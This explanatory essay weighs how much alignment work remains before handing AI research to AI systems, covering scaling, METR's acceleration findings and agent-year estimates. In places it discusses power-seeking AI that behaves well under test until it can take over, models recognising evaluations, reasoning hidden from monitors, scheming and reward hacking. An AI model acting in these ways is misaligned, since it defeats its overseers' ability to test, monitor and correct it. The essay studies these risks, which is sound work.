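Engineers usually make things reliable by watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky thinks this won't work for superintelligence, because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to fix it. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) says this starts to matter when AI systems first have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on the systems being unable to take over, and are safe only if the systems don't want to.

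Getting a system right takes more work when it can't be repaired after it fails. Suppose a design has 100 parts, each with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, which gives it about a 37% chance of having no flaws. If a flaw only causes a breakdown, the developers can run the system, find the fault and replace that part. If any flaw is fatal and they want a 95% chance of success, they have to reduce the risk in every part from 1% to about 0.05%. They have to work on every part because they don't know which ones are faulty. Yudkowsky makes this point with the Space Shuttle, whose builders did not know in advance that a rubber seal would be the part to fail.

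Carlsmith thinks people sometimes read too much into the idea of a first critical try. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a first critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. People also managed to land on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

Developers can also test AI in safer conditions and learn from any takeover attempts they catch. They might give a system a fake opportunity to seize power and see what it does, but this works only if the system can't tell that the opportunity is fake. Unlike a rocket, a system that seeks power has a reason to behave well in tests until it can succeed. The extra effort needed for the first critical try therefore depends mostly on whether the behavior of weaker systems, or of the same system under test, shows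 what a system would do when it could win.

People could also try to avoid the critical moment. Carlsmith thinks they should never let a single AI system become able to take over, and that this may be possible if people and other systems remain strong enough to stop it. Ensuring that all the AI systems together couldn't take over is harder, because people may need some of them to guard against the others. Handoff makes this harder still, since many copies of one system would be doing nearly all of a company's research. Developers would have to do most of their learning from mistakes before handoff.

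### How much work is left at handoff

Rogero guesses that by the time developers can build what Greenblatt calls a deferable AI, people will have done about 0.1% of the work of aligning a superintelligence. He offers the figure as an impression and doesn't derive it.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* gives a very different guess, that 10% to 20% of the work was already done in early 2026, after something like 10,000 researcher-years. The researcher-year figure comes from rough estimates by chatbots and could be nearly three times too high or too low. If 10,000 researcher-years are 10% to 20% of the job, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000. If they are 0.1%, it takes 10 million, or about three times the essay's estimate for all rocketry up to and including the Apollo programme. Rogero's guess implies an even larger total, because it refers to a later date, when people will have done more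 work.

Someone who favours the plan might accept the guess that humans will have done only 0.1% of the work, because the plan is for AI systems to do most of it. Rogero therefore also needs to show that the AI systems can't do the rest, and he gives two reasons for thinking they can't.

His first reason is that partial alignment wouldn't prevent a takeover, though it would change what happens afterward. Rogero counts an AI as aligned only if its main goal is to work out what people value and act on that. He argues that any other AI would get more of what it wants by seizing power, and will do so once it is clever enough to notice this and to succeed. His second reason is that he is about 70% confident that any amount of thinking power sufficient to solve alignment is also sufficient to outwit and defeat humanity. He thinks it makes little difference whether this power belongs to one brilliant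 system or is spread over 100,000 lesser ones.

Greenblatt accepts much of the second point. In the comments on Rogero's essay, he agrees that systems able to automate safety research would be a serious threat, and that they could probably take over the world within several years if people used them widely without strong precautions. But he asks why Rogero assumes that they would want to. Rogero replies that the assumption is built into the plan, because if developers could make a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment for them. Greenblatt answers that a system only just capable enough to automate the research may be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one.

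Greenblatt also asks for much less than Rogero does. The system must be trustworthy on hard research and have what he calls "mundane reflective stability", meaning it doesn't decide to conspire against people as it comes to understand its own motives and options. He thinks this is probably hard to achieve, but considers it reasonably likely that such systems would not scheme, even without a major advance in alignment.

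Carlsmith explains why a lower standard could be enough. If an AI reshapes the world according to its own idea of what is good, a small error in that idea could ruin the result, because the AI will pursue the idea so hard. But an AI that follows instructions and refuses to deceive its developers or escape their control can have quite strange motives and still be safe, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which makes some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use.

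This leaves several dangers. An AI that refuses to break its rules may still find a harmful action that they don't cover. It is also harder to predict how an AI with strange motives will act in new situations, and an AI could pretend that its motives are safe. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems of this kind, and wants people to do so for as short a time as possible. Rogero concedes that corrigibility and a narrow range of tasks might together be enough, but thinks this is well beyond current methods.

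Another reply to Rogero comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who expects that people could get useful alignment work out of AI systems even if those systems were misaligned and knew it. That would give humans more help before handoff, but the AI systems solely in charge afterwards would still need to be trustworthy.

A pessimist can accept the lower standard and still expect most of the work to come before handoff. Building a system that does honest research on hard questions, and can pass that honesty on to more capable successors, may already require solving the hardest parts of alignment. In that case, no first system would be as easy to align as Greenblatt hopes.

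Rogero's argument holds only if full agreement with human values is necessary, or at least if anything less is out of reach. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that premise, but it requires alignment to fail in ways that people can't discover and fix beforehand. The shortage of serial time is decisive only if there is also some necessary thinking that fast AI researchers can't do or can't be trusted with.

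Greenblatt and Carlsmith's argument requires that developers can build at least one system that can do the research and doesn't want power, even after it has time to reflect. That system's work must also be good enough to make its successor just as trustworthy. The argument doesn't require superintelligence to be easy to align, or humans to have done more than a thousandth of the work.

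## Does capability come cheaply from scaling?

Rogero claims that capability needs less careful aim than alignment. A more practical version of this claim is that developers can make an AI system more capable with few new ideas, by training a bigger model on more data with more compute. Nobody knows of a similar input that makes a system more trustworthy when developers simply add more of it. If both statements are true, making a system more capable takes little research, and the ratio of alignment effort to capability effort, in researcher-years, is high even if alignment isn't especially hard.

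Suppose a capability step takes 1,000 researcher-years with fixed compute, but only 200 if the company trains the successor with ten times as much compute. If aligning that successor takes 200 researcher-years either way, the ratio of alignment work to capability work is 0.2 with fixed compute and 1 with the larger training run. The ratio rises only because the company bought compute in place of 800 researcher-years of capability research.

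### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made a broad form of the claim in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods based on search and learning did better once computing power became cheap enough. Sutton called the lesson bitter because it meant that much clever work had made little difference in the end.

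A year later, Jared Kaplan and colleagues quantified the idea for language models. They found that "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, fell smoothly with bigger models, more data and more compute. When they chose model size and data well, loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. This return is small but predictable, so a company could estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for years each major model was trained on vastly more data than the one before, with consistent gains.

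Even in those years, scaling took some research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to a mistake in the 2020 formula that developers corrected only in 2022. They had been making their models too large for the amount of training text.

### Cheap in labour, expensive in money

Scaling is claimed to raise capability with little researcher effort, but it does take a lot of money. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade, while the compute each dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year. Together, these trends have let the compute used in the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. If a company's hardware spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from $100 million to nearly $10 billion in five years.

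Money doesn't seem to be enough either, because scaling also takes skill. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars it now takes to develop a leading model, and says three of them have not succeeded. It attributes Meta's trouble to dysfunction and turnover among its leaders.

Much of that skill is engineering. Engineers have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, collect and clean the data, and choose settings that are too expensive to test at full size. Still, this labour probably grows more slowly than the training run. A team that trains a model with ten times as much compute doesn't need ten times as many engineers. So a weaker version of the scaling claim is true, which is that larger runs still take work, but less of it per unit of compute.

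### Where the recent gains came from

Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in model capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress. These better methods give the same capability for less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders usually overestimated the amount. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

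Some of the evidence comes from comparing the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures only what the model learned in pretraining, whereas a capability index combines the finished model's scores on many tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

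| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the table's closest test of plain scaling. OpenAI pretrained a much larger model and got a clearly lower loss, but the model scored below o1, which was no better at predicting text than GPT-4o. o1 and o3 were trained with much more reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models show a smaller version of the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in pretraining loss.

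Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different data. It finds that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined and attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering.

A defender of the scaling claim can reply that this was one new idea, which developers then scaled up like everything else. The table can't rule that out, because it doesn't show how much compute went into reinforcement learning. Pretraining has also started to matter again. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before. The loss curve doesn't show whether larger runs, better methods or both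 caused this. The set of code is also small, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates how much of the gain in AI capability came from using more training compute and how much from using it more efficiently. Different models have taken different tests, so the researchers first used models that had some tests in common to put everything on one scale. They then combined the scores with data on training compute. They found that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 600 units of compute one year would take about 100 the next.

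If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, compute doubles twice a year and efficiency about 2.6 times. Better methods then account for about 56% of the combined growth. Some older estimates put efficiency gains at only threefold a year, which lowers the share to 44%. On these figures, scaling accounts for around half of the growth, and capability still depends heavily on research.

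### Do better methods depend on scale?

Developing better methods takes compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test them. Some methods also help large models a great deal but small ones only a little. The standard example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with training compute.

This makes the split between compute and methods less clear than the percentages suggest. If a method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it twentyfold for a large one, a company that scales up will record a twentyfold gain from algorithmic progress, while a company with the same researchers and a small computer will record a twofold gain. Most of the difference is due to the hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether past algorithmic progress would have looked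 slower if nobody had built the data centres, which is the right question to ask about the effort ratio.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a rough idea of progress at small scale. Patel and Han trained models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the models on fairly easy questions. With 10^19 operations per model, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

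If these two gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below the threefold to sixfold a year that others have estimated for larger models. We would expect this gap if many improvements help only at large scale, since 10^19 operations is ten million times less than 10^26. But the experiment also left out companies' secret methods and everything after pretraining, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

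Patel and Han's result also suggests that research involves more than clever ideas about algorithms. A large part of the gain came from finding, extracting and filtering text. This work is perhaps easier to hand to AI systems than inventing a successor to the transformer.

It would help to know how companies divide their compute between experiments and the final training of the models they release. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If developing a leading model costs billions, the final run may be a small part of that cost, though the two figures come from different years and the billions figure also covers other companies. A large budget for experiments would fit Kaplan's view that compute matters enormously for research even when the final runs are modest.

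### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Adding a lot of labour is a more direct test of whether labour matters. Anthropic has done this by giving its researchers AI assistants, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 measuring the effect.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 estimate includes unreleased Anthropic models. An earlier estimate, made without the newest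 of these, was about 1.7.

METR's staff also saw figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 people. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attribute roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stress that this number is very uncertain.

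These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all progress comes from compute. If compute and better methods each supplied half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, and compute went on contributing as much as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If compute had supplied 80% of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve six times as fast. The larger compute's share of past progress, the larger the jump in research productivity that has to be explained. METR itself had thought a large speed-up would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on compute.

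Extra labour nevertheless seems to have sped up progress much less than proportionally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and one person's gain isn't the company's. If the polls are right, though, a twelvefold gain in output came with only a doubling in the pace of progress, so something other than labour must have held progress back.

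Thomas Kwa of METR made a more cautious estimate from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic models, researchers had more than doubled their output if the code was as good as before. In one model, where coding is half the job and the other half goes no faster, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis.

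METR's conclusion has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the kind of judgement that alignment research needs. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Causes other than AI probably also played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025. But some growth rates were still rising, so METR may have underestimated the current pace.

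The public also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

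Most of this acceleration came from AI assisting people, so it doesn't show what would happen after handoff, when the supply of labour would grow with each successor.

### The returns parameter

Economists have a model for that situation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to ask whether AI systems could speed up AI progress dramatically through better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. In the model, A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

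rate of increase of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much research speeds up when labour is added, and β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The returns parameter, r = λ ÷ β, is roughly the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research labour.

Once AI systems do all the research, E depends on A, because a company whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. When r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time, and when r is below 1, each takes longer.

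Chan and colleagues take r from earlier work by Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first row below uses those averages and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The other rows lower λ and keep β the same.

| Returns parameter r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
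|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| About 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 |

If the pattern in the first row continued, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The data don't show which row is right. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas, about 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values both below and above 1. The interval for the third area, about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1.

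The estimates may also be too high. Compute grew rapidly over the period they cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The λ of 1.40 looks suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect some of the newcomers to duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each area, which can miss people in neighbouring fields.

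Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most count only gains in pretraining, but reinforcement learning has contributed a great deal since. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

It is well established that ideas get harder to find. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this doesn't imply that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so labour alone would have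 achieved less.

### When experiments run short

The model in the table doesn't include any shortage of compute for experiments. A company with a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips can't run a hundred times as many experiments.

How serious this is depends on how large experiments have to be. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute a month for experiments, and an experiment is informative only if it uses 1% as much compute as the final training run. If the final run takes 1,000 units, the company can do 100 experiments a month. If the final run grows to 10,000 units, it can do only 10. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data available that if experiments must grow in proportion to the final run, an explosion driven by software alone is not possible. In this analysis, more efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they stretch the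 compute for experiments and for final runs equally.

Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion. Methods like the transformer suggest they might, since researchers who tested them only on tiny models could have missed most of their advantage. Scaling laws suggest the opposite, because they let people predict the performance of large models from small ones. Better researchers might also learn more from each test, or find improvements that need no test.

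Small experiments can be productive. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. If a trick from the contest also cut 1% from the cost of a $100 million training run, it would save $1 million, or 400 times as much. Improvements to leading models must cost far more than $2,500 each, because thousands of people have already looked for the easy ones.

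Training time also limits progress. Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the fastest row of the table, software quality doubles in less than three months from the third doubling on. Developers could keep to that schedule only by shortening their training runs or by continuing to improve the same model after pretraining. Data may run short too, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even today's pace past 2028. AI research can cope with a shortage more easily than most fields, because AI agents can test a change and learn from the result.

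METR saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new methods would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But METR changed its view of these limits several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

### Does anything scale for alignment?

The other half of the scaling claim is that developers can't get alignment by adding compute. Anthropic's own tests give some reason to doubt this. In Kaplan's post, misalignment scores (lower is better) fall as the pretrained models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A larger model may better understand what its developers want, as Millidge would predict.

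A larger model may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. Kaplan warns that this growing awareness makes these scores harder to interpret, and a model that behaves well because it recognises a test would produce the same trend. Larger pretrained models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan thinks developers can partly keep up by making the AI systems that monitor them more capable too. Compute would then be improving safety, but this monitoring catches particular kinds of misbehaviour, such as tampering with tests, and doesn't make the successor itself more inclined to behave well.

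Scaling reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent gain in capability, may also create alignment work. If the tasks reward the wrong thing, more training can lead to more reward hacking, and someone then has to find and fix those tasks.

### Who gains from more AI labour?

If capability gains come mostly from more compute, a company that suddenly has a million AI researchers can't raise capability much faster than it can get chips. Moving many of those researchers to alignment would then slow capability gains only slightly. Alignment could also make better use of them, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, as Anthropic points out in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This advantage is limited because AI researchers use compute too, and some alignment experiments need the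 largest models.

Easy scaling looks much worse for alignment before AI systems can do alignment research. A company that buys more chips gets more capable models even if its researchers have few new ideas, while progress on alignment still depends on scarce human labour. Whether easy scaling helps or hurts alignment therefore depends partly on when AI labour becomes plentiful and trustworthy.

If research labour matters a lot, AI systems that do research speed up both alignment and capability work. Alignment narrows the gap with capability only if it benefits more from the extra labour. Any waiting that AI can't shorten also takes up a larger share of the time available. Limits on the size of training runs would delay capability progress less, because better methods would keep raising what a run of any given size can achieve.

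Anthropic's recent speed-up suggests that labour matters now, at least for tasks with clear measures of success. Compute may become the tighter limit later, when there are so many AI researchers that most of them are waiting for experiments. If so, extra labour would speed up capability research first, and would begin to help mainly alignment only after AI systems had become much more capable.

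## Estimates of the labour that alignment needs

A large supply of AI labour helps alignment keep up only if it exceeds what alignment needs. A few people have guessed at that amount, but in different forms, such as years of work, numbers of AI agents or shares of the whole job. Converting these guesses to agent-years makes them comparable. An agent-year is the work one AI agent does in a year at human speed, so an agent that thinks forty times as fast as a person does forty agent-years of work in a calendar year.

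An agent-year equals a researcher-year only if the agent is as good as a human researcher and works the same hours. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an essay by an employee of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, converts AI work into human work by assuming that a language model makes as much progress in 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as a human researcher makes in a second, a rate its author "more-or-less made up". If the true figure is 1,000 tokens, the same chips do a tenth as much research. The essay also triples the AI's speed because it can work around the clock, while people work about eight hours a day.

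### Twenty years from 100,000 agents

Greenblatt made the most specific guess in a comment on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), an essay defending the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He was guessing about the period after handoff, and assumed that developers had aligned the first deferable AI.

Greenblatt guesses that more than 100,000 agents, each at the level of that first system, would find alignment methods that keep working as AI improves if they worked in parallel for the equivalent of 20 serial years with matching compute. They would have to finish before capability rises three standard deviations above where it started, roughly the distance between an average researcher and a brilliant one. In his simple model, he assumes that AI takes over if they don't finish in time.

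Greenblatt's estimate of 20 years of work by "more than" 100,000 agents comes to at least 2 million agent-years. He called it a "really stupid guess" and somewhat more conservative than his actual view, so he thinks less labour might be enough. He didn't derive these numbers. He picked them to see how the rest of the calculation would come out.

Multiplying the two numbers also leaves out how far the work can be divided. Two million agents working for one year would supply the same 2 million agent-years as 100,000 agents working for 20 years, but they could replace the smaller group only if they could divide the work freely. If adding alignment researchers does little to speed up the work, as Soares fears, the 20 years of serial work matter more than the total number of agent-years. Greenblatt accepts that the returns to parallel labour may fall steeply, although he thinks AI agents might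 coordinate well enough to avoid this.

### A fifty-fold difference

Greenblatt had mentioned a much larger amount, 100 million agent-years, earlier in the same discussion. The book argues that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. Greenblatt asked whether this would still apply after a million AI systems, somewhat smarter than humans, had each spent 100 years on the problem.

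Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, thought developers were very unlikely to get so much work out of AI systems without a substantial pause or slowdown. Greenblatt disagreed and replied with the 20-year estimate. Habryka pointed out that this estimate had a fifth as many years and a tenth as many agents. He asked whether Greenblatt's estimates were so cautious that a fiftieth of the labour would make no difference.

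Greenblatt explained that the 100 million agent-years were an example of so much research that nobody could call the resulting methods current. The 2 million were perhaps his best guess at how much labour would remove most of the risk. He added that differences of five-fold in years and ten-fold in agents were within his margin of error. Habryka still disagreed, but found the lower number much less implausible.

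So Greenblatt didn't contradict himself, but his margin of error is enormous. If he could be wrong by a factor of fifty in either direction, alignment might need anything from 40,000 to 100 million agent-years. That range includes all the other guesses that can be put in this unit:

| Guess | Agent-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *How hard a problem is alignment?*, whole job | 50,000 to 100,000 | Chatbots' estimates of past work, and a guess that it was 10% to 20% of the total |
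| Greenblatt, work after handoff | At least 2 million | Intuition |
| Rogero, whole job | At least 10 million | The same estimate of past work, and an impression that humans will have done 0.1% of the total by handoff |
| Greenblatt, example of ample labour | 100 million | An illustration, not a requirement |

Yudkowsky's estimate of at least 30 years isn't in the table because he didn't say how many people would be working. It is not much longer than Greenblatt's 20 serial years, considering how much the two men disagree on most other questions.

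None of these numbers comes from measured progress on alignment. To measure it, someone would have to record how much labour it took to extend alignment from one generation of AI to the next, and then show that the newer system was as trustworthy as the older one. Recording the labour is tedious but possible, while showing trustworthiness is much harder, because a system that behaves well in tests may not be trustworthy.

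### Compared with the human effort so far

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010. These figures cover people at organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many researchers elsewhere. Only about one in six of the AI safety papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder.

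Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column from early 2026, reports that the data firm Glass.ai found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure.

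The first count lists 40 safety staff at Anthropic, while Glass.ai's lists 119. Glass.ai used a broad definition that includes security and protecting users' mental health, so many of the people it counted don't work on alignment. The worldwide number of alignment researchers could therefore be well below 600 on a strict definition, or well above 600 if it includes university researchers who work on alignment among other things.

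If the technical field grew steadily to 600 people, it did about 3,000 researcher-years of work between 2010 and 2025. This total is roughly compatible with the 10,000 in *How hard a problem is alignment?*, given that estimate's wide margin of error. Greenblatt's 2 million agent-years would be 200 to 700 times the work people have done so far, and 600 people would need more than 3,000 years to do it.

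The serial time in Greenblatt's guess is less extreme. MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, dates from 2000, so alignment research has already had more than 20 years. He is in effect asking for that much time again, but with 100,000 full-time experts from the start instead of a field that grew from a handful to several hundred.

In 2023, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a scale of how difficult AI safety might be, from trivial to impossible, and spread his probability across it. The points in between are the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP. Early steam boilers sometimes exploded, and engineers made them safer by learning from the accidents. Apollo needed a huge, organised effort towards a clear goal. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Theoretical computer scientists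 had been trying to answer it for half a century.

Greenblatt's guess is close to the figure for Apollo. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that all the work on rocketry, up to and including the Moon landings, took a little over 3 million researcher-years. But the difficulty of P versus NP can't be expressed as a larger number of researcher-years on the same scale. More mathematicians make a proof more likely, but nobody can work out in advance how many it would take. If alignment is that kind of problem, an estimate in agent-years is misleading however large it is.

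### OpenAI's four-year plan

The most prominent attempt to set a deadline for alignment was OpenAI's four-year plan of 2023, which, according to AXRP, was to finish by mid-2027. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to be used over the four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

To align its first automated alignment researcher, the team planned to use AI to help people judge work they couldn't easily evaluate themselves. It would then search the system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed. It would consider the problem solved only when other machine learning and safety researchers found the evidence convincing.

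OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left and about 25 people remained. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got anything close to the promised compute and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

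The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. 20% of the compute that OpenAI had in July 2023 also soon became a much smaller share of its total. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of today's supply will be less than 1% of the total in three years.

The plan is of little use as an estimate of labour. Twenty-five people working for four years would do only 100 researcher-years of work, so OpenAI must have expected AI systems to do nearly all of the alignment work, and it didn't say how much work that would be. The team's failure to finish doesn't show that four years was too short, because the team had less than one year and only part of the compute.

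OpenAI has since given the same percentage for a different kind of safety work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for a new monitoring system. This is ongoing compute for watching AI systems, and a company could use it for years without learning how to align a successor.

### The years before handoff

Greenblatt separately estimated how much safety research people will do, with growing help from AI, before the first deferable AI exists. Writing in late 2025, he assumed that AI would make labour in AI research about three times as productive by late 2028. Developers would then have a superhuman coder, an AI system better than the best human programmers, by late 2029, and would build the first deferable AI in late 2030.

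He expected safety research to go at its ordinary speed for the first three years, 2.5 times as fast in the fourth and 4 times as fast in the fifth. Five calendar years would then produce 3 + 2.5 + 4 = 9.5 ordinary years of safety research. Greenblatt thinks the two speed-ups are slightly conservative, but they depend on the AI systems not scheming and on developers getting reasonably good work out of them. The final year would be especially valuable because researchers could study systems close to the one they need to align.

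If the field starts with 600 people and grows by 21% a year, those 9.5 years amount to about 11,000 researcher-years, or around 0.5% of the 2 million agent-years that Greenblatt wants after handoff. He and Rogero therefore agree more than one might expect about how little of the work humans will have done by handoff, but they disagree about whether AI systems can be trusted with the rest.

Greenblatt's schedule may already be out of date. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by autumn 2026, two years before he expected the first large speed-up. If each milestone comes two years early, AI help arrives sooner, but the three ordinary years shrink to one and the total time for safety research falls from 9.5 years to 7.5.

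Greenblatt also guessed how likely developers are to fail at this stage if a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of AI takeover. His answer depends heavily on whether the company spends the 5% well or, as he expects by default, less well:

| | Good allocation | Default allocation |
|---|---|---|
| The deferable AI schemes | About 15% | About 25% |
| It doesn't scheme, but developers still can't or don't hand over successfully | 20% | 60% |
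| Overall chance of failure | About 25% | About 70% |

He thought a deferable AI would have a 40% chance of scheming if no special effort were made. The default column is consistent, since a 75% chance of avoiding the first problem and a 40% chance of avoiding the second give a 30% chance of success. The same calculation for good allocation gives a 32% chance of failure, not 25%, but these are quick guesses. They also leave out other ways to avoid disaster, such as slowing down or following a plan that doesn't need a handoff.

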